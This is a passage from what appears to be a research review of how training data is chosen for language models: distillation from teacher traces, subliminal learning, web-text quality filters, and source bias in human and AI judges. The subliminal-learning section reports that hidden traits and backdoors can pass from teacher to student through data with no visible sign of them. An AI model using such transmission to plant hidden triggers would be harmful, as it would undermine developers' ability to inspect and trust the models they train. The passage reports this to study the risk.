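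For this kind of data, students trained on everything the teacher wrote do almost as well as students trained only on traces with correct answers. The quality of the reasoning may still matter, because a trace with a wrong answer may contain one mistake among many sound steps. The incorrect attempts also probably came more often from hard problems, which may have taught the students more and hidden some of the harm from errors.

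Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further in *Beyond Semantics* and kept only the form of the reasoning. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the cells that a standard search algorithm had explored, and a correct path. In one version of the data, they replaced each maze's log with one from an unrelated maze.

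Models trained without logs solved 10.0% of new mazes, those trained with the right logs solved 79.9%, and those trained with swapped logs, which didn't match the maze, solved 83.3%. So writing intermediate text can help a model even if the text has nothing to do with the problem. But the experiment doesn't show that a student can learn from form alone, because the swapped logs were still coherent, unlike Li and colleagues' shuffled traces, and the final paths were still correct.

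A student's answers can also improve while its reasoning gets worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined medical reasoning before and after distillation. Among the steps that proposed possible diagnoses, the share with factual errors rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. Some chains of reasoning wrongly ruled out a diagnosis and still ended at the right option. A benchmark that scores only final answers would miss these errors, though a doctor relying on the explanation might notice them.

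### The strongest teacher is not always the best

A source rule usually favors the strongest available teacher. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested that choice by training five students on traces from each of 11 teachers. These are some of the average scores on four math benchmarks:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Qwen 2.5 3B student | Llama 3.1 8B student | Qwen3 14B student |
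|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 28.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 28.2 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 26.5 | 74.6 |

The 3-billion-parameter student learned more from Qwen3-8B than from DeepSeek-R1, while the 14-billion-parameter student learned more from DeepSeek-R1. No single ranking of teachers by size or score can therefore be right for both. GPT-OSS-120B, a strong model from OpenAI, was a poor teacher for all the students.

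The researchers suggest that a good trace is new to the student but not too strange. For each token $k$, they take its probability $p_k$ according to the student and its rank $r_k$ in the student's list of likely next tokens. They then calculate

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k -\log p_k},$$

where a lower value is better. A token with a probability of 0.1 that ranks second contributes a ratio of about 0.9. A very familiar token, with a probability of 0.9 and first place, gives 9.5, and a very strange one, with a probability of 0.001 and 50th place, gives 7.2. Across the teachers, this measure tracked how well each student did after training, with an average rank correlation of 0.86.

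Familiarity may also explain why human solutions can make poor training data. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that student models learned more from human-written solutions after a language model had paraphrased them. In such cases, preferring human text would mean choosing the less effective training data.

Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, kept 5,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and replaced the reasoning with traces in the style of the student's model family, Qwen. The student's score rose from 64.6 to 68.3 on one programming benchmark and from 52.4 to 59.5 on another. This is weak evidence, because Wang ran each version once and one student's score halved and recovered during training. A familiar style isn't enough to make a good teacher, since traces and answers from a large Qwen model worked much worse than Claude's.

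The mismatch can do more damage when the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, a method called *on-policy distillation*. For each token $x_t$ the student writes, the teacher $T$ supplies the signal

$$d_t = \log p_T(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the prompt and everything the student has written so far. This is the logarithm of a density ratio, like the ideal reward for source-labeled pairs, so it includes no separate check of whether the answer is correct.

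In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) used this method to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. The student initially scored 7.10 out of 100. One teacher was a copy of the student that had improved to 14.65 through reinforcement learning, and it raised the student's score to 13.55. Two much stronger teachers, with scores of 30.42 and 34.99, lowered it below 4. With these teachers, the student's typical reasoning shrank from about 57,000 tokens to fewer than 4,000.

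On competition math, a student also learned more from an improved copy of itself than from a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. Both successful teachers were derived from their students, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of similar reasoning from the benefit of a shared origin. The method is of limited use to a developer who doesn't already have such a teacher, because training the programming teacher took about 21 times as many tokens as training the student from it.

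### Traits that no reader can see

A student trained on text that includes "I am Qwen" becomes more likely to introduce itself that way. The Olmo 3 filter against mentions of other model developers can prevent this because the unwanted text is visible.

Some traits pass through text that contains no visible sign of them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment:

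1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. A student trains on these answers.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The effect occurs even after researchers filter out every reference to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors (hidden behaviors that a trigger activates) passed to students in the same way, so the effect isn't limited to harmless preferences.

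Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by assuming that teacher and student start from the same parameters. In a simplified version of their argument, acquiring the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small step $\Delta$. This changes its output on any prompt by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its parameters move by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

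$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student therefore moves toward the teacher whenever the trait affects the teacher's output at all, even if the teacher is prompted only for numbers. A student with different initial parameters has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. Using versions of Pythia, a small open language model, they gave teachers a favorite animal and trained students on the teachers' number lists. Control students trained on numbers from models without the preference.

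| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gains are percentage-point increases in the probability that the student names the teacher's favorite animal. Some preferences also passed between models with different architectures. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the students worse at ordinary text, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

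Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues generated new lists that kept those frequencies but chose every number independently, and these produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models. In OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order or context of the numbers must matter more there.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with versions of Pythia saved during pretraining. When teacher and student were the same version, the effect was weak for early versions and rose sharply for later ones. Pairing different versions showed that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities. For example, a version saved after 85,000 training steps was better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one.

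These results extend the idea of a source cue beyond what a reader would call style. Removing headings, matching lengths or deleting the teacher's name would not change which numbers the teacher tends to produce. Reading the text more carefully wouldn't help either, since each list of numbers is a good answer to the request. The risk is greatest when teacher and student come from the same model, which is also the pairing that worked best in Ma's experiments.

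## Do web-text filters select for quality or for origin?

Many web-text filters select pages that resemble text from sources the developer trusts. This can raise a model's benchmark scores considerably, but a page can resemble a trusted source without being accurate or well written.

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict huge amounts of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that also contains a lot of spam and boilerplate. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so developers train a small classifier to choose the pages:

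1. They take documents from trusted sources, such as Wikipedia, as positive examples.
2. They take random web pages as negative examples.
3. They train the classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. They score every page in the crawl and keep those with the highest scores.

The first two steps label text by its source, so a poor Wikipedia article counts as good and an excellent essay on a personal website counts as bad. The finished classifier uses each page's text, but only to estimate where the text came from.

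Let $p_T(x)$ and $p_W(x)$ be the probabilities that the trusted sources and the raw web produce document $x$. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the ideal classifier's score is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(x) + p_W(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_W(x)}.$$

The filter therefore ranks pages by a density ratio, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. A reward model trained on source-labeled pairs ideally produces the same ranking. But the language model is never trained to raise the filter's score, so a bias in the filter affects its training only through which pages the filter selects.

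### From GPT-3 to DataComp-LM

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes an early filter of this kind. Its positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages popular on Reddit. Its negative examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl.

GPT-3's filter was partly random. It kept a page with score $s$ if a random number from a Pareto distribution was greater than $1 - s$, which happens with probability $(2 - s)^{-9}$ at the setting OpenAI chose. The filter therefore kept every page with a score of 1, 42% of pages with a score of 0.9, and 2.6% of pages with a score of 0.5. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some unlike the trusted sources. It reported that the filter improved the model's predictions on several other kinds of text, but gave no figure.

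*The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used the same rule with a similar classifier. OpenAI's setting would have kept about 6% of pages, so the dataset's developers chose a looser setting that kept 24%. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that stricter filtering improved performance up to a point and then reduced it, perhaps because the classifier's score is only a rough proxy for quality.

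Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared filters more systematically in *DataComp-LM*. They collected 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023, cleaned it with simple rules, removed duplicates, and trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents. The negative examples were random pages that had passed the cleaning rules. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-generated instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

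They kept the top 10% of pages and called the result DCLM-Baseline. To test their choices, they trained models with 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100:

| Positive examples | Pages kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | Top 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | Top 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | Top 20% | 38.7 |
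| Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, as for GPT-3 | Top 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | Top 10% | 35.7 |
| Popular web pages | Top 10% | 34.7 |

RefinedWeb, a dataset made with similar cleaning rules but no such classifier, scored 36.9. Choosing pages that resembled Wikipedia may therefore have been worse than using no classifier, although the comparison isn't exact because the filters started from a reproduction of RefinedWeb. Even a good source can be a poor guide to which web pages will help a model.

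In another test, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training text with text from Wikipedia, books and other curated sources. This raised a weaker web dataset's score by 2.2 points but lowered DCLM-Baseline's by 1.2.

### Whose writing gets through?

For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

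Each of these effects was small. A school's average score was about one percentage point higher if local home values were twice as high, or if the share of adults with a college degree was 17 points higher. Together, all the school and neighborhood factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Using the first or second person lowered a piece's score by about 5 points.

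The differences between schools don't prove that the filter was wrong, because richer schools may produce better-edited newspapers. Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared its scores with other measures of quality:

- *Factual reliability.* They found no significant difference in scores between 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones.
- *Essay grades.* On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' grades was only 0.12. The essay question predicted the filter's score much better than the grade did.
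- *Literary awards.* Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than nonfiction, and even lower than fan fiction.

The essays are the best evidence that the filter did not select for quality, since examiners had read each one. The news test is less direct because its reliability ratings apply to whole outlets, so they are source labels too.

The study didn't train language models on the filtered text, so it doesn't show how these preferences affect a model. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open pretraining datasets, but filters are only one possible cause.

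### Why doesn't the filtered text match the trusted text?

Developers often assume filtering works by finding more text like the trusted set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training models with 350 million parameters on more and more strictly filtered subsets of a web dataset. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and how well it predicted text from the trusted set.

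Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. For most trusted sets, however, as filtering became stricter, models got better at predicting the trusted text at first and then got worse. When the trusted set was OpenOrca, a collection of GPT-written reasoning, the model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted OpenOrca worse than one trained on unfiltered data.

A filter based on the density ratio compares how common a kind of document is in the trusted set with how common it is on the web. Suppose one kind makes up 10% of the trusted set and 5% of the web, and another makes up 1% of the trusted set and 0.01% of the web. The ratios are 2 and 100, so a strict filter takes the second kind first, even though the first is ten times as common in the trusted set. Selecting the documents most unlike the ordinary web can therefore leave out much of what the trusted set contains.

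Nait Saada and colleagues divided a trusted set into tenths by filter score. As filtering became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth, which was also the most similar to ARC-Easy, and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The researchers conclude that filtering raises benchmark scores mainly by removing bad text, including the kind found in the trusted set.

They also compared filtering with importance sampling, which selects web text to match the trusted set as a whole. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, models trained on importance-sampled text predicted OpenOrca better, but models trained on filtered text were more accurate on ARC-Easy.

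Another experiment used the 20% of web pages ranked most similar to OpenOrca as a new, much larger trusted set. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1%. A second filter used the set as its positive examples, and a model trained on that filter's top 1% of pages scored 53.8%. Nait Saada and colleagues take this as evidence that filtered text can be better than the trusted text. But the trusted text here was already filtered web text, and keeping 1% of pages is stricter than keeping 20%, so the experiment doesn't show that filtered pages are better than a large, carefully curated collection.

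They also doubt that the filter's score measures quality. They argue that training on cleaner data should sometimes help a model predict messier data better than training on the messier data would. This happened when they made text messier by shuffling tokens in some documents, but not consistently when they ranked text by filter score. They conclude that the score mostly reflects style and subject. But the test is demanding, because good textbooks might teach a model a lot without helping it predict forum chatter.

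### Are benchmark gains enough?

A developer could reply that none of this matters if the model is better. Few people need a model that predicts OpenOrca well, and benchmark scores are closer to what users want. Human judgment may not be a better guide. Li and colleagues found that people's ratings of documents were of limited use for identifying good training data, and Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a guide to building a web dataset, argues that people can't always recognize high-quality text by reading it.

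This reply is convincing for the abilities that benchmarks measure. But a filter that removes poetry or dialect could make a model worse at both without lowering its score on a science test. Developers can also choose trusted text that resembles the test. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, using ARC-Easy itself as the trusted set raised ARC-Easy accuracy the most.

The benefit of filtering also depends on the available computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted three other text collections better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, including one made with DCLM-Baseline's filter. That filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models trained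 on the same text many times.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of DataComp-LM's raw text could become better than filtering it at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is roughly ten million times the computation used to train Li and colleagues' final 7-billion-parameter model, so filters should remain useful for some time.

### Rating the content instead

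Some filters learn from content labels. For FineWeb-Edu, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller classifier then learned to reproduce those ratings so it could score the rest of the web with less compute.

In Li and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on source labels filtered web pages better than a language model asked whether each page was helpful. With the same starting pages, 1-billion-parameter models scored 30.2 using the classifier, 28.6 using the language model's judgments and 27.5 using neither filter. DCLM-Baseline also did better than FineWeb-Edu (48.9 against 41.9 for 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same number of tokens), but those datasets differ in more than the filter.

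Content ratings can also favor a trusted source's style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar filters rose slightly more. Depending on the filter, about 5% to 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a well-organized page is easier to learn from.

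People rated 100 of the pages by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the Llama model's. The researchers had picked these pages because their scores rose sharply after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

Developers also combine source labels with quality ratings. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a filter whose positive examples include OpenHermes, ELI5, educational materials, and pages that a language model rated above 4. Both approaches are still in use, and *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes efforts to extend them to other languages, including one with separate classifiers for 20 languages.

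### Showing the model the source

A developer can instead keep the text and tell the model where it came from. In *metadata conditioning*, each training document begins with information such as its web address, $u$. The model learns $p(x \mid u)$, the probability of a text $x$ given its source, rather than $p(x)$ alone. OpenChat's source tags work similarly, but it also gives one source more weight. Metadata conditioning doesn't require the developer to decide in advance which sources are better.

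*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels training documents with their web addresses, then removes the addresses near the end of training so that the model also works without them. The method made pretraining up to 33% faster. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could also improve the model's answers or reduce harmful ones, so users can choose a source's style when they need it.

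Training a model on text labeled with its web address can make the model depend on that address. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested metadata labels on artificial languages with known rules. Given a short prompt without metadata, models trained with metadata were worse at inferring the text's hidden properties than models trained without it. With longer prompts, both did about equally well.

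### Preferring human or older text

As machine-written text spreads, some developers treat human authorship as a sign of quality. *FineWeb Filtered*, a small public dataset described as containing only "high-quality, clean" documents, excludes pages that a detector flags as AI-generated. The detector can only estimate from the text whether a person wrote it, so the filter can also reject human writing.

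A text's date can be a more reliable clue. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that the share of web pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. They used pre-2022 pages to measure how often detectors wrongly flag human text, so they partly assume that those pages contain little AI text. This is reasonable because few people had access to capable language models then.

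Researchers who build detectors of LLM-generated text also rely on dates. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) takes its human examples from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and *DetectRL-X* (2026) takes them from before 2022. Both papers use the date only to label authorship, and DetectRL-X filters its human texts for quality separately.

Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, cites a 404 Media report that the book-database firm ISBNdb offers AI developers printed books from before 2022 as training data. These books appeal to developers because they avoid *model collapse*, in which models get worse by training on machine output.

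A date cutoff is a wasteful way to filter web pages. In August 2026, pages without AI text outnumbered pages with it by about three to one, so rejecting all recent pages would discard mostly human writing, along with any information about recent events. The share of AI text ranged from 11.6% on the most central websites, as measured by links from other important sites, to 27.5% on the least central.

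Older web text isn't always good, but it may contain less junk. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes a collection of South Slavic web text. After checking the most common websites by hand, its developers removed 1% of the texts gathered in 2021 and 2022. In their 2024 collection, the share of low-quality or automatically generated text was 15 times as high. They think text-generation tools are the likely cause.

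DataComp-LM shows that human authorship and usefulness for training are distinct. Its most successful filter used machine-generated answers as examples of good text to filter web pages from before 2023, most of which people had probably written.

Knowing the source can still help when a text looks normal but is worthless. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' web crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. One of its pages got into the FineWeb dataset, whose language filter rated the text 98.5% likely to be English. FineWeb's filters would keep only about 3% of such pages, but the researchers still recommend checking either whether the content is correct or where it came from. Checking the source takes much less work, since a developer who identifies a maze can block the whole site without reading its pages.

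## Do judges who read the content avoid the problem?

Judges who read the content, whether people or models, only partly avoid the problem. They often prefer the same generators, so a model trained on their labels can learn to recognize those generators. Some of this preference is deserved, since a better generator should win more often. Unlike a source rule, a judge can still prefer the weaker generator's response when it happens to be better.

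### Human labels that follow the generator

EmoPrefer is a dataset for testing how well models judge descriptions of emotion. Each example has a video clip, two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in it, and a person's choice of the more accurate one. Predicting that choice should require watching the video. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does.

They used 1,625 pairs written by seven generators, with two different generators in every pair. They compared judges based on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with simple predictors that never saw the descriptions or the video. The scores are weighted F1, which is close to accuracy here:

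| Predictor | What it received | All pairs | Pairs that broke the usual pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Lengths | 56.1 | 18.8 |
| Simple | Names of the generators | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Simple | Lengths and names | 65.8 | 9.8 |
| Trained judge | Descriptions | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge | Descriptions, video frames and sound | 66.8 | 27.5 |
| Untrained judge | Descriptions, video frames and sound | 64.3 | 36.5 |

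The simple predictors did so well because the generators had very different win rates. People preferred the most successful generator's description in 79% of its pairs and the least successful one's in 32%. Always choosing the description from the generator with the higher win rate matched the human label 66% of the time. The judges didn't receive the generators' names, but a basic word-counting classifier could identify the generator from a description with 99.5% accuracy.

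The last column covers the 552 pairs in which the person preferred the generator with the worse record. Trained judges preferred the generator with the better record on 63% to 80% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that they relied on the source, but the percentages may overstate the problem. Only one person labeled each pair, so some labels are probably mistakes, and an accurate judge would prefer the generator with the better record on those pairs.

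The comparison between the two trained judges is stronger evidence. On pairs of similar length, the judge given only text scored 65.6 and the one given video and sound scored 65.3. If the second judge had been checking the descriptions against the video, it should have scored higher.

Yang and colleagues also trained a text judge whose scores were nearly unrelated to length and to the generators' records. It scored 50.5, about the same as guessing. They warn that this may have removed real signs of quality that go together with style. A generator may have a good record because it describes emotions accurately, so they don't conclude that people choose by style alone. The untrained judge's choices also matched the record on 64% of the unusual pairs, although it had no labels to learn from. Those choices may reflect the same style preferences people have, or real differences in quality.

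### The same pattern in video benchmarks

Human preferences between AI-generated videos are even easier to predict from the source. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, examined three benchmarks that test whether video reward models agree with people. For each pair, they predicted the winner from the two generators' record against each other in the rest of the data:

| Benchmark | Generators | Accuracy from generator names alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
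|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

VideoReward, which learned from human preferences, did worse than the names alone on all three. It may also have carried over the rankings in its training data. People preferred videos from the generator CogVideo 44.8% of the time in that data but only 28.1% of the time on VBench-2.0, where VideoReward's scores implied 40.9%. VideoReward overrated both generators in its training data and underrated both new ones. With only four generators, this pattern would occur by chance one time in eight, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

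### Why strong-against-weak tests miss the problem

Suppose a benchmark pairs a strong generator with a weak one, and the strong one's response is better in 80% of pairs. A judge that only recognizes the strong generator and picks its response scores 80%, the same as a judge that evaluates the responses and makes a mistake on one pair in five. Their scores therefore don't show which judge evaluates content. If both responses in each pair come from the same generator, the first judge does no better than chance, while the second can still choose based on quality.

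Li, He and colleagues built such pairs by damaging one aspect of a generated video. In one test they cut the video into six segments and reordered them, which keeps every frame. People identified the original in all 45 pairs they rated. The best reward model, VideoReward, was right 60.8% of the time.

PickScore's results show how misleading the usual tests can be. The model scores each frame separately, so it cannot detect the order of events. It was right on only 45.0% of the reordered videos, but it ranked first among 11 models on pairs of videos from a stronger and a weaker generator, with 81.3% accuracy.

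Same-generator tests have limits too. The two responses may be closer in quality, which makes the task harder for any judge, and artificial damage may not resemble the mistakes generators normally make. A low score on reordered videos shows that a judge misses the order of events, but the judge may still use the content to assess other things.

Mixing generators does less harm if each of them supplies both good and bad responses. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test in which a reward model must find the one accurate answer among four. They tried versions with all four answers from the same model and versions with answers from a mixture of models. Neither kind was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions were closely correlated. For a test of following precise instructions, however, they always used a single model, so that an answer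 that followed the instruction wouldn't lose to a better-written one from another model.

Surface cues can still predict the right answer in such a benchmark. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that apologetic refusals predicted the correct answer almost perfectly in RewardBench 2's safety section, and that headings helped predict accuracy in its factual section. The refusals are part of what makes the safety answers correct, but headings don't make an answer accurate.

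The damaged videos also show that a label can be good even if nobody examines the pair. Li, He and colleagues trained a reward model on 160,000 automatically labeled pairs, and in most of them both videos came from the same generator. It did better than VideoReward on one of four human-labeled benchmarks and worse on the other three. When they used each reward model to train a video generator, raters preferred the videos from the generator trained without human labels in 56.2% of 240 comparisons. The developer knows which video is worse from having damaged it, which is much stronger evidence than the size of the model that generated it.

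### Do AI judges favor their relatives?

A judge can add its own source bias. Malik and colleagues used reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tülu to rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. They grouped the reward models by base model. Each group ranked answers from its own base model, or from close relatives of that model, slightly higher than the other groups did. The difference was statistically significant and remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

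Language models used as judges sometimes favor answers from their own developer's models more than people do. According to *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer, one answer fulfilled a harmful request and the other refused it, so a difference in how GPT-5.1 and people judge refusals probably explains part of the gap.

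A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. To separate this from favoritism, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer when a competitor's was better. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one and measured again. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after subtracting the votes for the other models' answers.

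The remainder was substantial for some large models. On MMLU questions that Llama 3.3 70B had answered incorrectly, it gave its own answer a 65.4% chance of being better, 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. This result comes from only 58 questions.

Other studies disagree about how common self-preference is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers 0.32 to 2.94 places higher than outside judges did. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that the apparent preference disappeared after accounting for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

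Names can bias a judge even when style doesn't. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match model names with positive and negative words. When the prompt didn't identify the model, it showed no clear preference between "GPT" and "Gemini". It favored "GPT" in 94% of its choices when a prompt identified it as ChatGPT, but in less than 1% when a prompt falsely identified it as Gemini. Removing names from the responses is therefore sensible, although the writing style can still reveal the source.

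### When the judge is related to the teacher

A judge can also favor a student that learned from the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate student on each model's answers. The same three models then judged the students against one another.

Let $w_i(s_j)$ be the win rate that judge $i$ gives to the student of teacher $j$, and let $\bar w(s_j)$ be the average win rate that judges $i$ and $j$ give that student. The leakage score for two teachers is

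$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w_i(s_i)-\bar w(s_i)}{\bar w(s_i)}+\frac{w_j(s_j)-\bar w(s_j)}{\bar w(s_j)}\right].$$

If each judge picked its own student 60% of the time, the score would be 20%. For Mistral 7B students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect is common but does not appear in every pair.

The effect was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teachers' series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when they came from older series. In the evidence on distillation, GPT-4o scored the GAD students, which had learned from GPT-5-Chat, another OpenAI model, so leakage may have raised their scores a little.

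When asked, the judges couldn't reliably pick out their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. A judge may therefore prefer a familiar style without recognizing its source. The score compares two judges with each other, not with people, so it doesn't show which judge is closer to the truth.

### Can labels alone pass on a judge's traits?

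In one experiment, Li, Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini only to label pairs of existing answers, then trained student models on those labels with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for training on text that GPT-4o and Gemini had written. Judges can apparently pass on some of their preferences through labels, but less than through their writing.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, asked whether labels can also transmit a trait that has nothing to do with the responses. Their student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model with an instruction saying that it loved a certain animal. It gave each sequence $y$ the score

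$$\log p(y \mid x, \text{animal instruction}) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{neutral instruction}).$$

The highest-scoring sequence became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. The researchers then trained one student on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. They compared both with a control student on 50 questions about its favorite animal. The table shows how often each student was more likely than the control to name the judge's animal:

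| Judge's animal | Normal labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

For cats and lions, the labels clearly carried the preference, even though the student wrote every sequence without any instruction about animals. Nobody could have noticed the preference by reading the numbers.

This judge, however, scored sequences by the logarithm of a density ratio, so it favored those that an animal-loving model was relatively more likely to write. That makes its labels closer to source labels than to ordinary judgments. When the researchers instead had the judge pick the better of two sequences, the effect disappeared or reversed. A judge that already had the preference from earlier training passed it on in some cases but not others. The student and judge also shared a base model, which makes subliminal learning easier. The experiment shows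 that labels can carry a hidden trait, but not that ordinary judges often transmit one.

### When is it worth overruling the source?

Suppose the favored generator gives the better response in a share $q$ of pairs, and a judge is right in a share $a$, with errors unrelated to the generator. When the judge disagrees with the source rule, the probability that the judge is right is

$$\frac{a(1-q)}{a(1-q)+q(1-a)}.$$

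When a judge and the source rule disagree, the judge is right more than half the time only if its accuracy $a$ is greater than the rule's accuracy $q$. If the rule is right 80% of the time, a judge with 70% accuracy is right in 37% of their disagreements, and a judge with 90% accuracy is right in 69%. Using a mediocre judge can therefore make the labels less accurate.

Disagreements between the judge and the source labels also change what the student can learn. A student that recognizes the generator can bring its loss on source labels close to zero. But if a judge goes against the source in 20% of pairs, a student that relies only on the source can't get its loss below 0.50. At that point, each exception has four times as much influence on the next update as an ordinary pair, which pushes the student toward features the exceptions share. It may learn to recognize better reasoning or the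 judge's preference for long answers.

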